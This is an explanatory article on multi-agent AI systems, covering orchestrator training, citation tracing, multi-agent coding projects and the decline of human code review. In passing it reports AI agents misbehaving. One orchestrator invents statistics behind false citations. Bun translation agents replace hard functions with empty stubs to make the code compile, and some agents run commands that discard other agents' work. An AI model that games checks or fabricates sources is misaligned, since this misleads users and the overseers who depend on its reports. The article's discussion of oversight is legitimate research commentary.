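To find where an error began, the researchers compared each agent's output with its inputs. If the orchestrator had handled a sentence and its citations correctly, they checked the agent that wrote the supporting passage, and kept working backward until they found a fault or reached an original document. They separated hallucinations from three kinds of citation error: relying on uncited material, giving no citation, and giving too few. Citation errors made up 99% of the MS-Agent errors that began with the orchestrator. Some citations pointed to another agent's notes instead of a source, which is useless to a reader who can't see the notes.

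The agents that summarised one document at a time were the most reliable, making mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of samples. AI-Q's searchers made mistakes in 62.0% of samples when they summarised all the results of a query together. As in OpenAI's book summariser, the small pieces were mostly sound, and the problems arose in combining them.

The orchestrators are not responsible for all of this. AI-Q's orchestrator made mistakes in 30.9% of its sampled sentences, compared with 70.8% for the researchers below it. The tracing starts from the final report and stops at the first fault it finds, so if an orchestrator mishandles a claim, the error counts as the orchestrator's even if the claim was already wrong. A language model made these judgements, and it chose the same label as human annotators for 76% of 50 test sentences.

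Replacing the researchers' notes with the original snippets raised AI-Q's citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% on a larger set of questions. Adding a single instruction not to use information without citations had almost the same effect. The standard errors are around four points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But using the original snippets is consistent with Anthropic's advice to have subagents save some outputs to files and pass the lead agent a reference to them, so that fewer details get lost in retelling.

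TrajectoryKit is the most worrying case because its orchestrator often invented statistics and cited sources that did not contain them, yet the system was competitive with MS-Agent on a standard measure of report quality. A developer who trained or selected systems on that measure alone would have had little reason to notice the false citations.

Checking all this by hand is slow. The annotators, graduate students used to academic reading, needed about 10 minutes per sentence, roughly as long as OpenAI's labellers had needed for a piece of a book. The annotators had to search everything the agent had received, so a reader who only follows a link should be faster. But at three minutes each, 100 citations would still take five hours, which is more time than most people who ask for a report have. Checking a random sample of 20 would take one hour.

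Even a complete check would show only whether the sources support the statements, and readers also need to know whether the statements are true. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, requires graders to judge separately whether the original citation supports a claim and whether the claim is true given all the evidence. Graders may not use new sources to make up for a bad citation. A report's overall conclusion may also rest on a comparison that none of its sources makes, which leaves the recommendation without a citation even if every figure has a good one.

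## Kimi's agent swarm and learned decomposition

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model to split tasks and has published what the training rewarded. Anthropic, by contrast, changed how Claude's Research feature splits questions mainly by rewriting its prompts. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on Moonshot's open model of that name, describes a multi-agent system called Agent Swarm. Zhang's survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), calls Agent Swarm the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell coding products that run several agents, but they have not disclosed whether they train the models to coordinate.

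According to Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm*, the idea came from an employee who was automating the daily collection of stock information. After writing a hundred lines of if-else code, she realised she was building a multi-agent system by hand, and the team wondered why a model could not design one itself.

### Training only the orchestrator

The orchestrator can search, browse and run code, and it has two tools for managing subagents. One creates a subagent with a name and a system prompt, the standing instructions that set its role and limits. The other sends a subagent a task in ordinary language and later returns a single message from the subagent. The orchestrator decides how many subagents to create, when to create them and what each one does.

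During training, Moonshot AI updated only the orchestrator. The subagents ran on frozen versions of the model saved at an earlier stage. The training algorithm treated their answers as input to the orchestrator, much like search results, and not as behaviour to improve.

One reason for freezing them was credit assignment, the problem of working out which decisions contributed to a result. As *Kimi K2.5* points out, whether the final answer is right does not show whether each subagent did its work correctly. In the town council's bus example, the subagent that swapped two digits in the price would have shared the reward for a correct "no", and training would have reinforced its misreading. The other reason was stability, because an orchestrator trained at the same time as its subagents would be learning to manage subagents that kept changing. To save computation, the team began with small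 subagents and later moved to larger ones.

OpenAI had dealt with credit assignment in its book summariser by paying labellers to judge the work on individual subtasks. Moonshot AI avoided the problem by not training on the subtasks. With both methods, the final score cannot distort how the subtasks are done, but only OpenAI's method involved checking whether they were done well.

### Rewards for splitting

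The company calls its method parallel-agent reinforcement learning, or PARL. For a task x and a solution y, the reward is:

r_PARL(x, y) = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf(x, y)

The last term, r_perf, scores the whole solution. The other two are temporary aids, each meant to prevent a particular failure.

- **r_parallel** rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. Without it, training tends towards "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator does everything itself, one step after another. An orchestrator that delegates badly gets worse answers when it delegates, so it may give up before it has learned how.
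- **r_finish** rewards the share of subtasks that subagents complete. It prevents "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator collects the first reward by starting many subagents without dividing the task in any meaningful way.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training. Moonshot AI did not publish their starting values. If both began at 0.25 and every term ran from 0 to 1, a swarm whose subagents all finished but whose final answer was wrong would at first earn 0.5, a lone agent with the right answer would earn 1, and a swarm with the right answer would earn 1.5. By the end of training, these rewards would be 0, 1 and 1. Splitting the task would then raise the reward only if it led to better answers or made them possible within the limit on steps.

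The technical report does not explain what counts as completing a subtask. If returning an answer is enough, the subagent that misread the bus price would have completed its subtask.

The choice of training tasks also encouraged splitting. Moonshot AI wrote prompts that a single agent would struggle to complete within its limits, such as searches across many independent sources, analysis of long documents and large batches of downloads. The prompts did not tell the model to work in parallel. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training. These results are good evidence that a model can learn to delegate when the tasks favour it. They are weaker evidence for the company's further claim that the orchestrator learns whether to split a task at all, because tasks chosen this way give it little practice in recognising when not to split.

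### Critical steps

Moonshot AI limited each run by its critical steps, a measure of how long the run takes when subagents work at the same time. A run consists of stages. In each stage t the orchestrator takes some steps of its own, usually one, and may then wait for a group of subagents. Only the slowest subagent in the group counts:

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main⁽ᵗ⁾ + maxᵢ S_sub,i⁽ᵗ⁾)

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step and starts three subagents, which take 8, 10 and 12 steps. The run takes 1 + 12 = 13 critical steps. If the orchestrator splits the same 30 steps of work into 2, 2 and 26, the run takes 27, only four fewer than if one subagent had done everything. The measure therefore favours pieces of similar size.

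It puts no limit on the total amount of work. Adding twenty subagents that take 12 steps each would raise the first run's total from 31 steps to 271 but leave it at 13 critical steps. Users pay for that work, and according to the help page, swarm tasks consume significantly more credits than ordinary agent tasks.

Checking also tends to add more critical steps than searching. If the orchestrator starts a second stage in which one subagent spends six steps verifying the findings, the total rises from 13 to 20. An extra searcher taking six steps in the first stage would have added nothing to the total. An orchestrator trained under a limit on critical steps therefore has reason to verify findings only where doing so raises the final score, not where it would only help a person trust the result.

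### What the swarm gained

Moonshot AI tested the swarm on BrowseComp, which Anthropic had also used, and on WideSearch, which tests whether agents can gather many facts from different sources and scores each item with the F1 measure. These are the company's own results for three generations of the model:

| Model | BrowseComp, one agent | BrowseComp, one agent with context management | BrowseComp, swarm | WideSearch, one agent | WideSearch, swarm |
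|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2.5 | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| K2.6 | – | 83.2 | 86.3 | 80.8 | – |
| K3 | 90.4 | 91.2 | – | – | – |

Moonshot AI emphasises the swarm's 17.8-point gain over a single K2.5 agent on BrowseComp. But that agent automatically failed any task that overflowed its context window of 256,000 tokens. When it could discard its history and continue, it scored 74.9, 3.5 points behind the swarm. Anthropic's multi-agent system had a similarly small lead over Claude Opus 4.6 working alone. On WideSearch, the swarm led by 6.3 points, averaged over four runs, but the single agent again had no way to manage its context.

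The largest gain in quality came on Moonshot AI's internal test, where the score rose from 41.6 to 58.3. The test's tasks include reading more than 100 documents and writing more than 100,000 words, and the company designed them to reward parallel work.

The gain in speed is more convincing. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, reports that the swarm needed 3 to 4.5 times fewer critical steps than a single agent to reach the same WideSearch score, with larger reductions at higher scores. The technical report gives the same range for the reduction in execution time. As the target score rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time rose from 1.8 to more than 7 times a common baseline, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6. Step counts and execution time need not agree, because opening a long PDF may take far longer than a quick search, but one would expect a large speedup when many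 searches don't depend on each other.

The next version came out in April. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, it raised the maximum number of subagents from 100 to 300 and the maximum number of steps from 1,500 to 4,000. The swarm's lead on BrowseComp was 3.1 points, about the same as before. A single K2.6 agent scored higher than the K2.5 swarm on both BrowseComp and WideSearch, though on WideSearch it now used context management.

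Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (July 2026) reports 91.2 on BrowseComp for a single agent with compaction. With a context window of a million tokens and no other help, K3 scored 90.4, higher than either published swarm result. The launch table has no swarm score, so it is unclear whether a swarm would still help on this test. Within six months, a better model had raised the score of a single agent with context management by about 16 points, compared with the three or four points added by a swarm. According to the help page, Agent Swarm now runs on K3 and still uses PARL. Its speed may be a better reason to use it than any gain in score.

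Moonshot AI compares the trained swarm with a single agent, but not with an orchestrator that had the same tools and no parallel training. Some of the gain may therefore come simply from having subagents, and the published scores don't show how much the model learned about splitting tasks. The technical report also omits the swarm's total token counts and how often subagents made mistakes or repeated each other's work. Zhang cautions that the company's figures lack independent verification. They are also not always consistent. The help page says the swarm raised BrowseComp accuracy from 15.9% to 33.3%, far below the figures in the technical report, and does not explain the difference.

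### Whether the subtasks stay readable

Ought had predicted that developers would be drawn towards training on final scores, and that the parts of their systems would then no longer be interpretable on their own. K2.5 fits the first half of this prediction well, since its auxiliary rewards disappear and the final outcome then determines what the orchestrator learns. None of the published reward terms measures whether a person could understand a subtask, judge its answer, or see why the orchestrator split the task as it did.

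The second half is harder to confirm, because the subtasks Moonshot AI has published are readable. In one example, a user asked for a web page about a complete playthrough of the game *Black Myth: Wukong*, recorded in 32 videos totalling 24 hours. The orchestrator gave each video to a subagent, which had to record the events in a named file. After reading the 32 files, it started nine more subagents to cut clips. It gave one of them the exact command to cut ten seconds from the prologue, starting at 5 minutes 40 seconds, and anyone could check that clip in less than a minute.

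The company chose this example. Training also doesn't fully explain the split, because the orchestrator was following written instructions to use parallel subagents for videos over 25 megabytes. Checking the clips is easy but doesn't reveal missing events. If a subagent overlooked a fight in hour 17, the orchestrator would leave it out, and a viewer would have to watch the recording to find out.

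Freezing the subagents probably helps keep the subtasks readable, because a frozen subagent already understands ordinary instructions and can't learn a private code with the orchestrator. Switching from small subagents to larger ones should make such a code less useful too, since phrasing that works on only one model may fail on the next. Freezing also prevents the problem Ought worried about, because the final score never trains the subagents.

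Moonshot AI's help page calls the design "Freeze the Players, Train Only the Coach" and claims that it provides clear accountability. Based on the technical report, accountability here seems to mean that it is clear during training which agent to adjust. It does not mean that a user can tell which subagent made a mistake.

The orchestrator could still drift in ways that freezing the subagents does not prevent. It might learn to exaggerate a task's importance because frozen subagents then search harder, which would mislead a reader about the task's purpose. It might also leave something out, like the delivery dates in the bus example, and the wording of the other subtasks would not reveal the omission.

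Each subagent returns only the results relevant to its task, without the full trace of how it found them. This keeps the orchestrator's context window clear, as in Anthropic's Research, but the orchestrator has to combine findings without seeing how the subagents reached them. Users can watch the task list and the creation of subagents in real time, but the steps on the help page don't include a chance to approve the split or correct a subtask before the finished files arrive.

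Users may also have less influence over how a task is divided than they expect. Moonshot AI warns that K3 can be too proactive because its training emphasised long, difficult tasks. When a request is ambiguous, the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf, so the company advises developers to write stricter limits into the prompt. In a swarm, a wrong guess about what the user wanted could affect every subtask.

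Researchers could test Ought's prediction directly by asking people to explain subtasks from the beginning, middle and end of training and to judge the answers. If people did worse on later subtasks, outcome training would be making the decomposition less useful for oversight. Moonshot AI has published no such test, so K2.5 shows that an outcome-trained orchestrator can produce readable subtasks, but not that it does so reliably.

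### Other orchestrators trained in 2026

*AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an orchestrator that can only delegate subtasks or give a final answer. For each subtask, it specifies an instruction, the context the subagent will see, the tools it may use and the model it will run on. The instruction includes success criteria, which are meant to guide the subagent but would also help a person judge whether it had done its job.

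Ruan and colleagues trained the orchestrator to imitate expert runs, which improved its first-attempt score on GAIA, a test of general assistants, by a reported 11.51%. In a separate experiment, they left the model itself unchanged and used another model to revise the orchestrator's prompt based on its runs. This raised the score by 3.03% and cut average cost by 18.5%. Their stated objective is task success minus a penalty for cost. Unlike critical steps, this objective discourages needless subagents even when they run in parallel.

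*E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which came out in September, describes the system whose design sounds most like Ought's. Its orchestrator works towards one milestone at a time and is prompted for milestones that are "concrete and independently verifiable". For each milestone, it plans the subtasks, marks which depend on others, and assigns them to frozen agents. It then uses the results to choose the next milestone. This is meant to avoid planning a long task in full before anything is known, and to make the decisions evaluated in training smaller.

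To evaluate a decision, the training program returns to that point in a run, keeps everything before it, and has the orchestrator choose again. It then completes the run from each alternative and compares the results. If n runs follow from a decision and k of them end in a correct answer, the performance reward is:

R_perf = 1 − B(k + 1, 2n − k + 2) / B(k + 1, n − k + 1)

Here B is the beta function. The reward is the probability that the decision has a higher true success rate than a hypothetical one that failed in all n runs, given a uniform prior on both rates. A decision with no successes gets 0.5. A perfect record earns a higher reward over more runs, with 0.83 for one success in one run and over 0.99 for four in four.

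This comes closer to judging how the task is split than anything in the published K2.5 reward, and it addresses credit assignment for the orchestrator's decisions. OpenAI's labellers also judged one node at a time, but they did so by reading the work. Here a milestone's reward depends on the answers that come after it, so an obscure milestone that leads to correct answers scores higher than a clear one that doesn't.

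A second reward favours decisions that lead to runs that use fewer resources. The third, for completeness, checks that the output has the required fields, that the subtasks don't depend on each other in a circle, that the assigned agents exist, and that the plan runs and produces a result. It doesn't check whether milestones can be verified. Verifiability depends on a line in the prompt, which the orchestrator could learn to ignore without losing any reward.

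Liu and colleagues report gains of 0.7 to 3.8 points over the strongest competing methods on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, research and tasks in simulated environments. If verifiable milestones contribute to those gains, developers have a commercial reason to keep them, and a person could check the work at the same milestones. No one had to check it during training, because programs supplied all the rewards.

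*Sage-A1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, by contrast, trains the subagents too. A teacher model first carries out tasks in both roles, and the team then uses the orchestrator's record and each subagent's record as separate training examples. Each subagent returns its result with an assessment of its own work, the supporting evidence and any remaining issues. This format is the most useful of the four for a human checker, who could start with the problems the subagent reports. The team uses these reports to help the orchestrator find gaps and conflicts, and to select runs for training.

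The team also trained the model to stop and check its progress. While the team collected training data, a supervisor model reviewed research runs and stepped in when the agent kept repeating searches or reached an important conclusion. The team then deleted the supervisor's prompts and rewrote its reflections as the agent's own reasoning. The finished model decides when to check and what to examine. This removes the need to run a second model, but it means the agent is checking its own work.

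## Coding with many agents

The subagents in Anthropic's Research feature and in Kimi's search tests mostly read. Coding agents also write, and their changes to a program can break it when combined, even if each change is sensible on its own.

### The dispute of June 2025

Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, made this the basis of a general warning in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025). In his example, an orchestrator has to build a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. It assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first misreads its task and produces scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros., the second produces a bird that moves nothing like the one in the original, and the orchestrator then has to combine the two into a game.

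Giving both subagents the user's request would help, but in real work the request is often spread over a long conversation, and the orchestrator has usually looked through files before deciding how to split the job. Yan therefore recommended sharing an agent's full trace, not just single messages. Even that isn't enough if the subagents work at the same time, because neither can see what the other is doing. Nobody specified a style, so each has to pick one, and they may draw the bird and the background in different styles. Yan's second principle is that "actions carry implicit decisions", and that conflicting decisions produce bad results.

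He advised developers to rule out, by default, any design that broke either principle. A single agent working through the job in order satisfies both. For very long jobs, he suggested adding a model that condenses the history.

He also gave a real example of a split that developers had abandoned. In 2024, many coding tools had a large model describe a change in words and a small model rewrite the file. The small model often misread the description because of slight ambiguities, and by 2025 one model usually did both steps.

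Anthropic published its account of Research the next day. The two posts largely agreed about coding, although they look like opposites. Anthropic wrote that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can truly run in parallel than research does, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time. Yan observed that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, never ran a subagent alongside the main agent and usually used one only to answer a question. In September he was still arguing against using multi-agent systems, in a session written up as jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), which compares passing context between agents to a game of telephone.

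### What the two companies built next

By April 2026, Cognition was using several agents on one task, though mostly with only one of them writing code. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) describes a loop between Devin and a reviewing agent. The reviewer checks each pull request, a set of changes proposed for the shared code. It finds an average of two bugs per pull request, about 58% of them severe. These are Cognition's own figures, and Yan gives no rate of false alarms.

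The loop works best when the reviewer starts without any of the coding agent's context. Yan explains that a reviewer that sees only the changes has to work out what they do, and may question something the user wrongly asked for. Its context is also short, so it suffers less from context rot. The coding agent, which knows what the user wanted, then decides which findings to act on. Starting the reviewer without context is compatible with Yan's first principle, though it seems to contradict it, because a reviewer that changes nothing can't make a conflicting choice.

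In another experiment, a cheap, fast model could consult a stronger one when it was stuck. Cognition's SWE-1.5 model did this poorly because it was bad at choosing when to ask and what to ask about. The setup worked better when both models were strong. People who supervise a stronger model by asking it subquestions face a similar difficulty, because that method also depends on the weaker party asking good questions.

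Cognition has also moved towards the design it once warned against. A manager Devin can now split a large job among child Devins and combine their work. At first, the managers gave overly detailed instructions despite having little context on the code, and wrote as if the children had the same information they did. Yan still considers free-form networks of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction".

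Anthropic's Claude Code now has an experimental feature called Agent Teams, in which several agents write code at once. It also has dynamic workflows, which run many agents through a repeated procedure.

### How a coding team works

*The Code Agent Orchestra* (Osmani, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. The orchestrator writes a brief for each piece of work. Each agent works in its own worktree, a separate working copy of the code, so its unfinished changes can't overwrite another agent's.

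In one demonstration, subagents built a small website for saving bookmarks. One wrote the database code while another wrote the rules for valid input, and each left a short report of what it had built. A third waited for both reports and then wrote the server that connected the parts. The whole job used about 220,000 tokens.

Agent Teams replaces the orchestrator's manual scheduling with a shared task list. A task that depends on another stays blocked until that one is complete. Agents can also message each other, so the one building a search function can tell the one building the search page what format the results will have. This addresses part of Yan's objection, because the first agent can make an implicit decision explicit before the second relies on it, but it only works for decisions that an agent mentions.

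Several checks stand between an agent's work and the shared code:

- The lead agent can require a plan before any coding. In another demonstration, it rejected a plan that left out a necessary change to the database.
- When an agent marks a task complete, a script runs the tests. If they fail, the agent has to continue.
- A reviewing agent, which can read the code and run tests but not edit, examines each finished task. Osmani suggests one reviewer for every three or four builders.
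- A person reviews the pull request before merging it.

Osmani says that three focused agents consistently outperform one generalist, but gives no measurements. He argues more persuasively that verification is the weak point of these set-ups. Existing tests may not cover what a new change breaks, and agents can write valid tests that miss the important cases, so he treats human review as a necessary safeguard.

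### Keeping the orchestrator's context clear

Rahul Garg, an engineer at Thoughtworks, argues in *The Orchestrator's Tax* (2026) that speed is an obvious reason to run agents in parallel but not the main one. Garg was using four subagents in Claude Code to reorganise part of a program. Three of them took about 12, 7 and 5.5 minutes, so running them together saved roughly half the time. When Garg accepted the orchestrator's suggestion to check on the agents, the tool copied a subagent's entire transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, into the orchestrator's context. A second check did the same.

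The tokens cost money once, but the transcript stayed in the context for every later step and distracted the model from things that mattered. Garg thinks a larger window would not solve this, because it only leaves room for more clutter. The orchestrator is the only agent whose context includes the reasons for earlier design decisions. Subagents are useful mainly because they can read files, try things that fail, and return only a conclusion.

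Garg also concluded that he had split the work too finely. Two subagents were changing different files in the same part of the program, and each had to learn how that part worked before it could start. He would now give such tasks to one agent. This should also prevent some of the conflicts Yan described, since agents' choices are most likely to conflict where their work overlaps.

Garg acknowledges that the evidence is thin. It comes mostly from one session without proper token accounting, and the claim that status checks were the largest cost came from the orchestrator when he asked it to criticise its own decisions. Keeping transcripts out of the way also makes oversight harder, because the reasons for a change remain in a record that probably nobody opens.

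He considered having the orchestrator ask for his approval before starting any subagents, but he expected to approve the requests without thinking. He therefore required approval only for large batches and for cases where it was unclear which agent should change a file.

### A compiler built without an orchestrator

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project from February 2026 in which no agent was in charge. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of Rust at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

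The agents chose their own tasks. Each worked on its own copy of the code and usually took the next obvious problem. To claim it, the agent added a text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system made the second choose another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its copy, uploaded the result and deleted its text file. A fresh session then began. A few agents had standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code or criticising the design.

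Tests checked the agents' code. While hundreds of tests were failing, the work was easy to divide because each agent could take a different failure. But building the Linux kernel was a single huge task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler that he could assume was correct. His test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel then worked, the selected files were fine. If it didn't, the program could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again, narrowing down the fault. If one file among 1,024 was bad, halving the number of possible files each time would find it in ten rounds. This allowed each agent to work on a different bug in different files.

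This is a clever way to make checkable pieces out of a task that seemed to have none, although a program judges them. Checking the pieces separately was not enough, because some pairs of files worked individually but failed together, and finding those pairs required another method.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests. He watched for recurring mistakes and designed new checks to catch them, but he doesn't describe reviewing individual changes. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic checks that stopped such changes from going in. Other faults remained:

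- The code the compiler produces runs less efficiently than GCC's does with all of GCC's optimisations switched off.
- The agents couldn't make one part of the start-up code for x86 processors small enough. It came to over 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows 32. The compiler calls GCC for that part instead.
- Its own assembler and linker, which finish the job of making a runnable program, were still somewhat buggy.

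Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, known for the compiler projects LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code afterwards and was generally impressed. Carlini himself, who used to test companies' software for security holes, was uneasy about programmers deploying code they had never personally verified.

### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

In May 2026, a larger project, the translation of Bun from Zig to Rust, split the work in a much more controlled way. Bun is a widely used set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. It consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, and it had crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause them. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes supervising the translation, which took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000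 at Anthropic's public prices. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was writing about his employer's model.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded it in a table. Sumner read both documents and tried the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448.

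The rest of the work ran through about 50 workflows, with up to 64 agents at once in four worktrees. Agents first translated one file at a time. They then fixed some 16,000 compiler errors, grouped by section of the code, and after that the commands and tests that failed. For each piece of work, one agent did the work, two reviewed it, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, they caught code that compiled but would have freed the same memory twice.

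Bun's existing test suite was the main check. It was written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version exactly as it had tested the Zig one. On one Linux system it ran 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the new code after every test had passed on all six platforms.

Sumner read only part of the code. The final change added 1,009,272 lines, and reading them at two seconds a line would have taken about 560 hours, more than twice the length of the project. He compared many files with the originals, checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences, and made sure the tests were running. When he found a fault, he usually changed the workflow rather than the code. For example, agents told to make everything compile began replacing difficult functions with empty ones and justifying workarounds in long comments. Sumner told the reviewing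 agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

Within minutes of starting on the full set of files, some agents were running commands that hid or discarded the others' unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands. Garg found one of his subagents using the same kind of command, though it did no damage.

The new version introduced 19 known regressions, or things that used to work and no longer did. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, code inside an assertion, a built-in check, always runs, but Rust removes the kind of assertion the agents used, along with any code inside it, from the version sent to users. One of these assertions contained a step needed to update web pages during development, so the updates worked in the developers' test builds and failed in the released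 version. In another case, an agent used a temporary value of 64 where the original could use 2,048, and noted that a later phase would replace it. No later phase did, and the number of file names Bun could store fell from 8.4 million to 270,272.

Sumner's team fixed all 19, and he lists 128 older bugs that the Rust version fixed. Claude Code switched to the Rust version in June. Willison (2026) confirmed in July that his copy of Claude Code contained it, although Bun's own users could still get it only as a preview.

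Both projects avoided the problem in the Flappy Bird example because most of the decisions had already been made. The C language has a specification and a trusted compiler to compare with, and Bun had half a million lines of working code. Yan says such demonstrations share a simple, verifiable test of success that most real software lacks. They are strong evidence that many agents can write code together when someone has already defined the right answer, but agents building a new product have far less to guide them.

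### What happened to human review

Most companies use coding agents on ordinary products, where people review the changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, and include all use of AI coding tools, not just teams of agents.

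| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The rise to 2.09 times the baseline was only partly due to AI. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and put AI's effect at about 1.46 times. Pull requests grew larger, so the increase doesn't seem to come from splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The researchers caution that their checks do not show the value of the added code.

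Reviewers couldn't keep up with the number of pull requests, which rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. As a rough calculation from these figures, for every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards. The number with a written comment from a reviewer rose from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more careful reviewing than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

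*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a similar pattern in code from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. It fell below 30% for heavily automated contributors, whom the study calls fleet operators. Some of this reflects the contributors themselves, since only about half of their pull requests received a review even before coding agents were in use. The gap for ordinary AI use disappears when the results are weighted by contributor.

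### What a stable revert rate shows

Less human review did not lead to an obvious drop in quality at the company studied by He and colleagues. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed almost the same, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly.

The merge rate is weak evidence, because a less strict review would also let more changes through. Reverts are more informative, since they happen after the review. If the automated reviewers had let through many changes that immediately broke the product, developers would probably have had to revert more of them. The stable revert rate therefore counts against a sudden collapse in quality. It is also consistent with the AI reviewers catching most of the serious bugs that people used to catch.

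But someone reverts a change only after noticing a fault, tracing it to that change, and deciding that undoing the change is better than repairing it. The revert rate therefore doesn't include security holes that nobody has found, or code that works but that no one on the team understands, which may only become a problem when they need to change it a year later. The total number of reverts can also grow while the rate stays stable. At the usage levels of April 2026, reverts per developer had risen to an estimated 1.4 times the earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests.

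He and colleagues also studied bug fixes, which rose to 2.6 times their earlier number per developer, faster than pull requests overall. This could mean that new code contained more bugs, or that developers had time to fix old ones. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the week or two after merging an AI-written change, which favours the second explanation. However, the data don't show whether a fix touched the same files as the change before it. The company may also have been more likely to label safer changes as AI-written.

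### Pull requests as checkable pieces

Despite these declines, software may be where task decomposition has best kept its use as a method of oversight. A 61-line pull request with its tests is close to what alignment researchers meant by a checkable subquestion. A programmer who knows the code can read it in minutes, run it, and keep it out of the product by refusing to merge it. Programmers were reviewing each other's pull requests long before models wrote any, so nobody had to persuade companies to adopt the practice for the sake of AI safety.

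Other evidence suggests that code review is holding up better than one company's figures imply. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the typical project in its sample merges almost no code without review, whether a person or an agent wrote it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than those from people. They also merged faster, perhaps because they were narrower in scope. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month, and received about 9% more comments.

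Reviewing each pull request separately leaves the composition step unchecked. Yan mentions product features that take ten pull requests. A reviewer can approve all ten without judging whether the feature is well designed, much as OpenAI's labellers could approve every summary in a tree without reading the book. A review comment also usually corrects only one change, unless someone turns it into a rule for later work, as Sumner did.

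Agents' tests may get the least attention from reviewers. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that, in projects that merge some changes without review, 69% of agents' pull requests for tests were merged unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. For changes written by people, the rates ranged only from 8% to 14% across all types. The study suggests that developers save their attention for changes that look risky, and adding a test looks safe because it doesn't alter the product. But those tests then affect which of the agents' later changes can merge.

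## Controlled tests of when splitting a task helps

Most of the comparisons so far changed several things at once. Anthropic's multi-agent research system probably used far more tokens than the single agent it beat, and Moonshot AI first compared its swarm with an agent that failed whenever its context window filled up. To measure what splitting contributes, a test has to keep the model, tools and budget the same and change only how the agents organise the work.

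### The same models with and without a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, set out to do this with 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave every arrangement the same prompts and tools. Besides a single agent, they tried four kinds of team:

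- independent agents, whose outputs the system joins together without comparing them
- subagents under an orchestrator
- peers who debate until they agree
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some messages between peers

The table gives average scores for a single agent and two of the teams. The agents in both teams work in parallel, but only one team has an agent that checks and combines the results.

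| Test | Single agent | Team with an orchestrator | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 34.9% | 63.1% | About 55% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | 62.1% | About 56% |
| Finding facts across websites (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | About 32% | About 21% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 44.4% |
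| Crafting objects in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 17.0% |

Working as a team lowered the score by an average of 0.3% across all six tests and four kinds of team. That average includes a relative gain of 80.8% on the financial tasks and a loss of 70% on PlanCraft.

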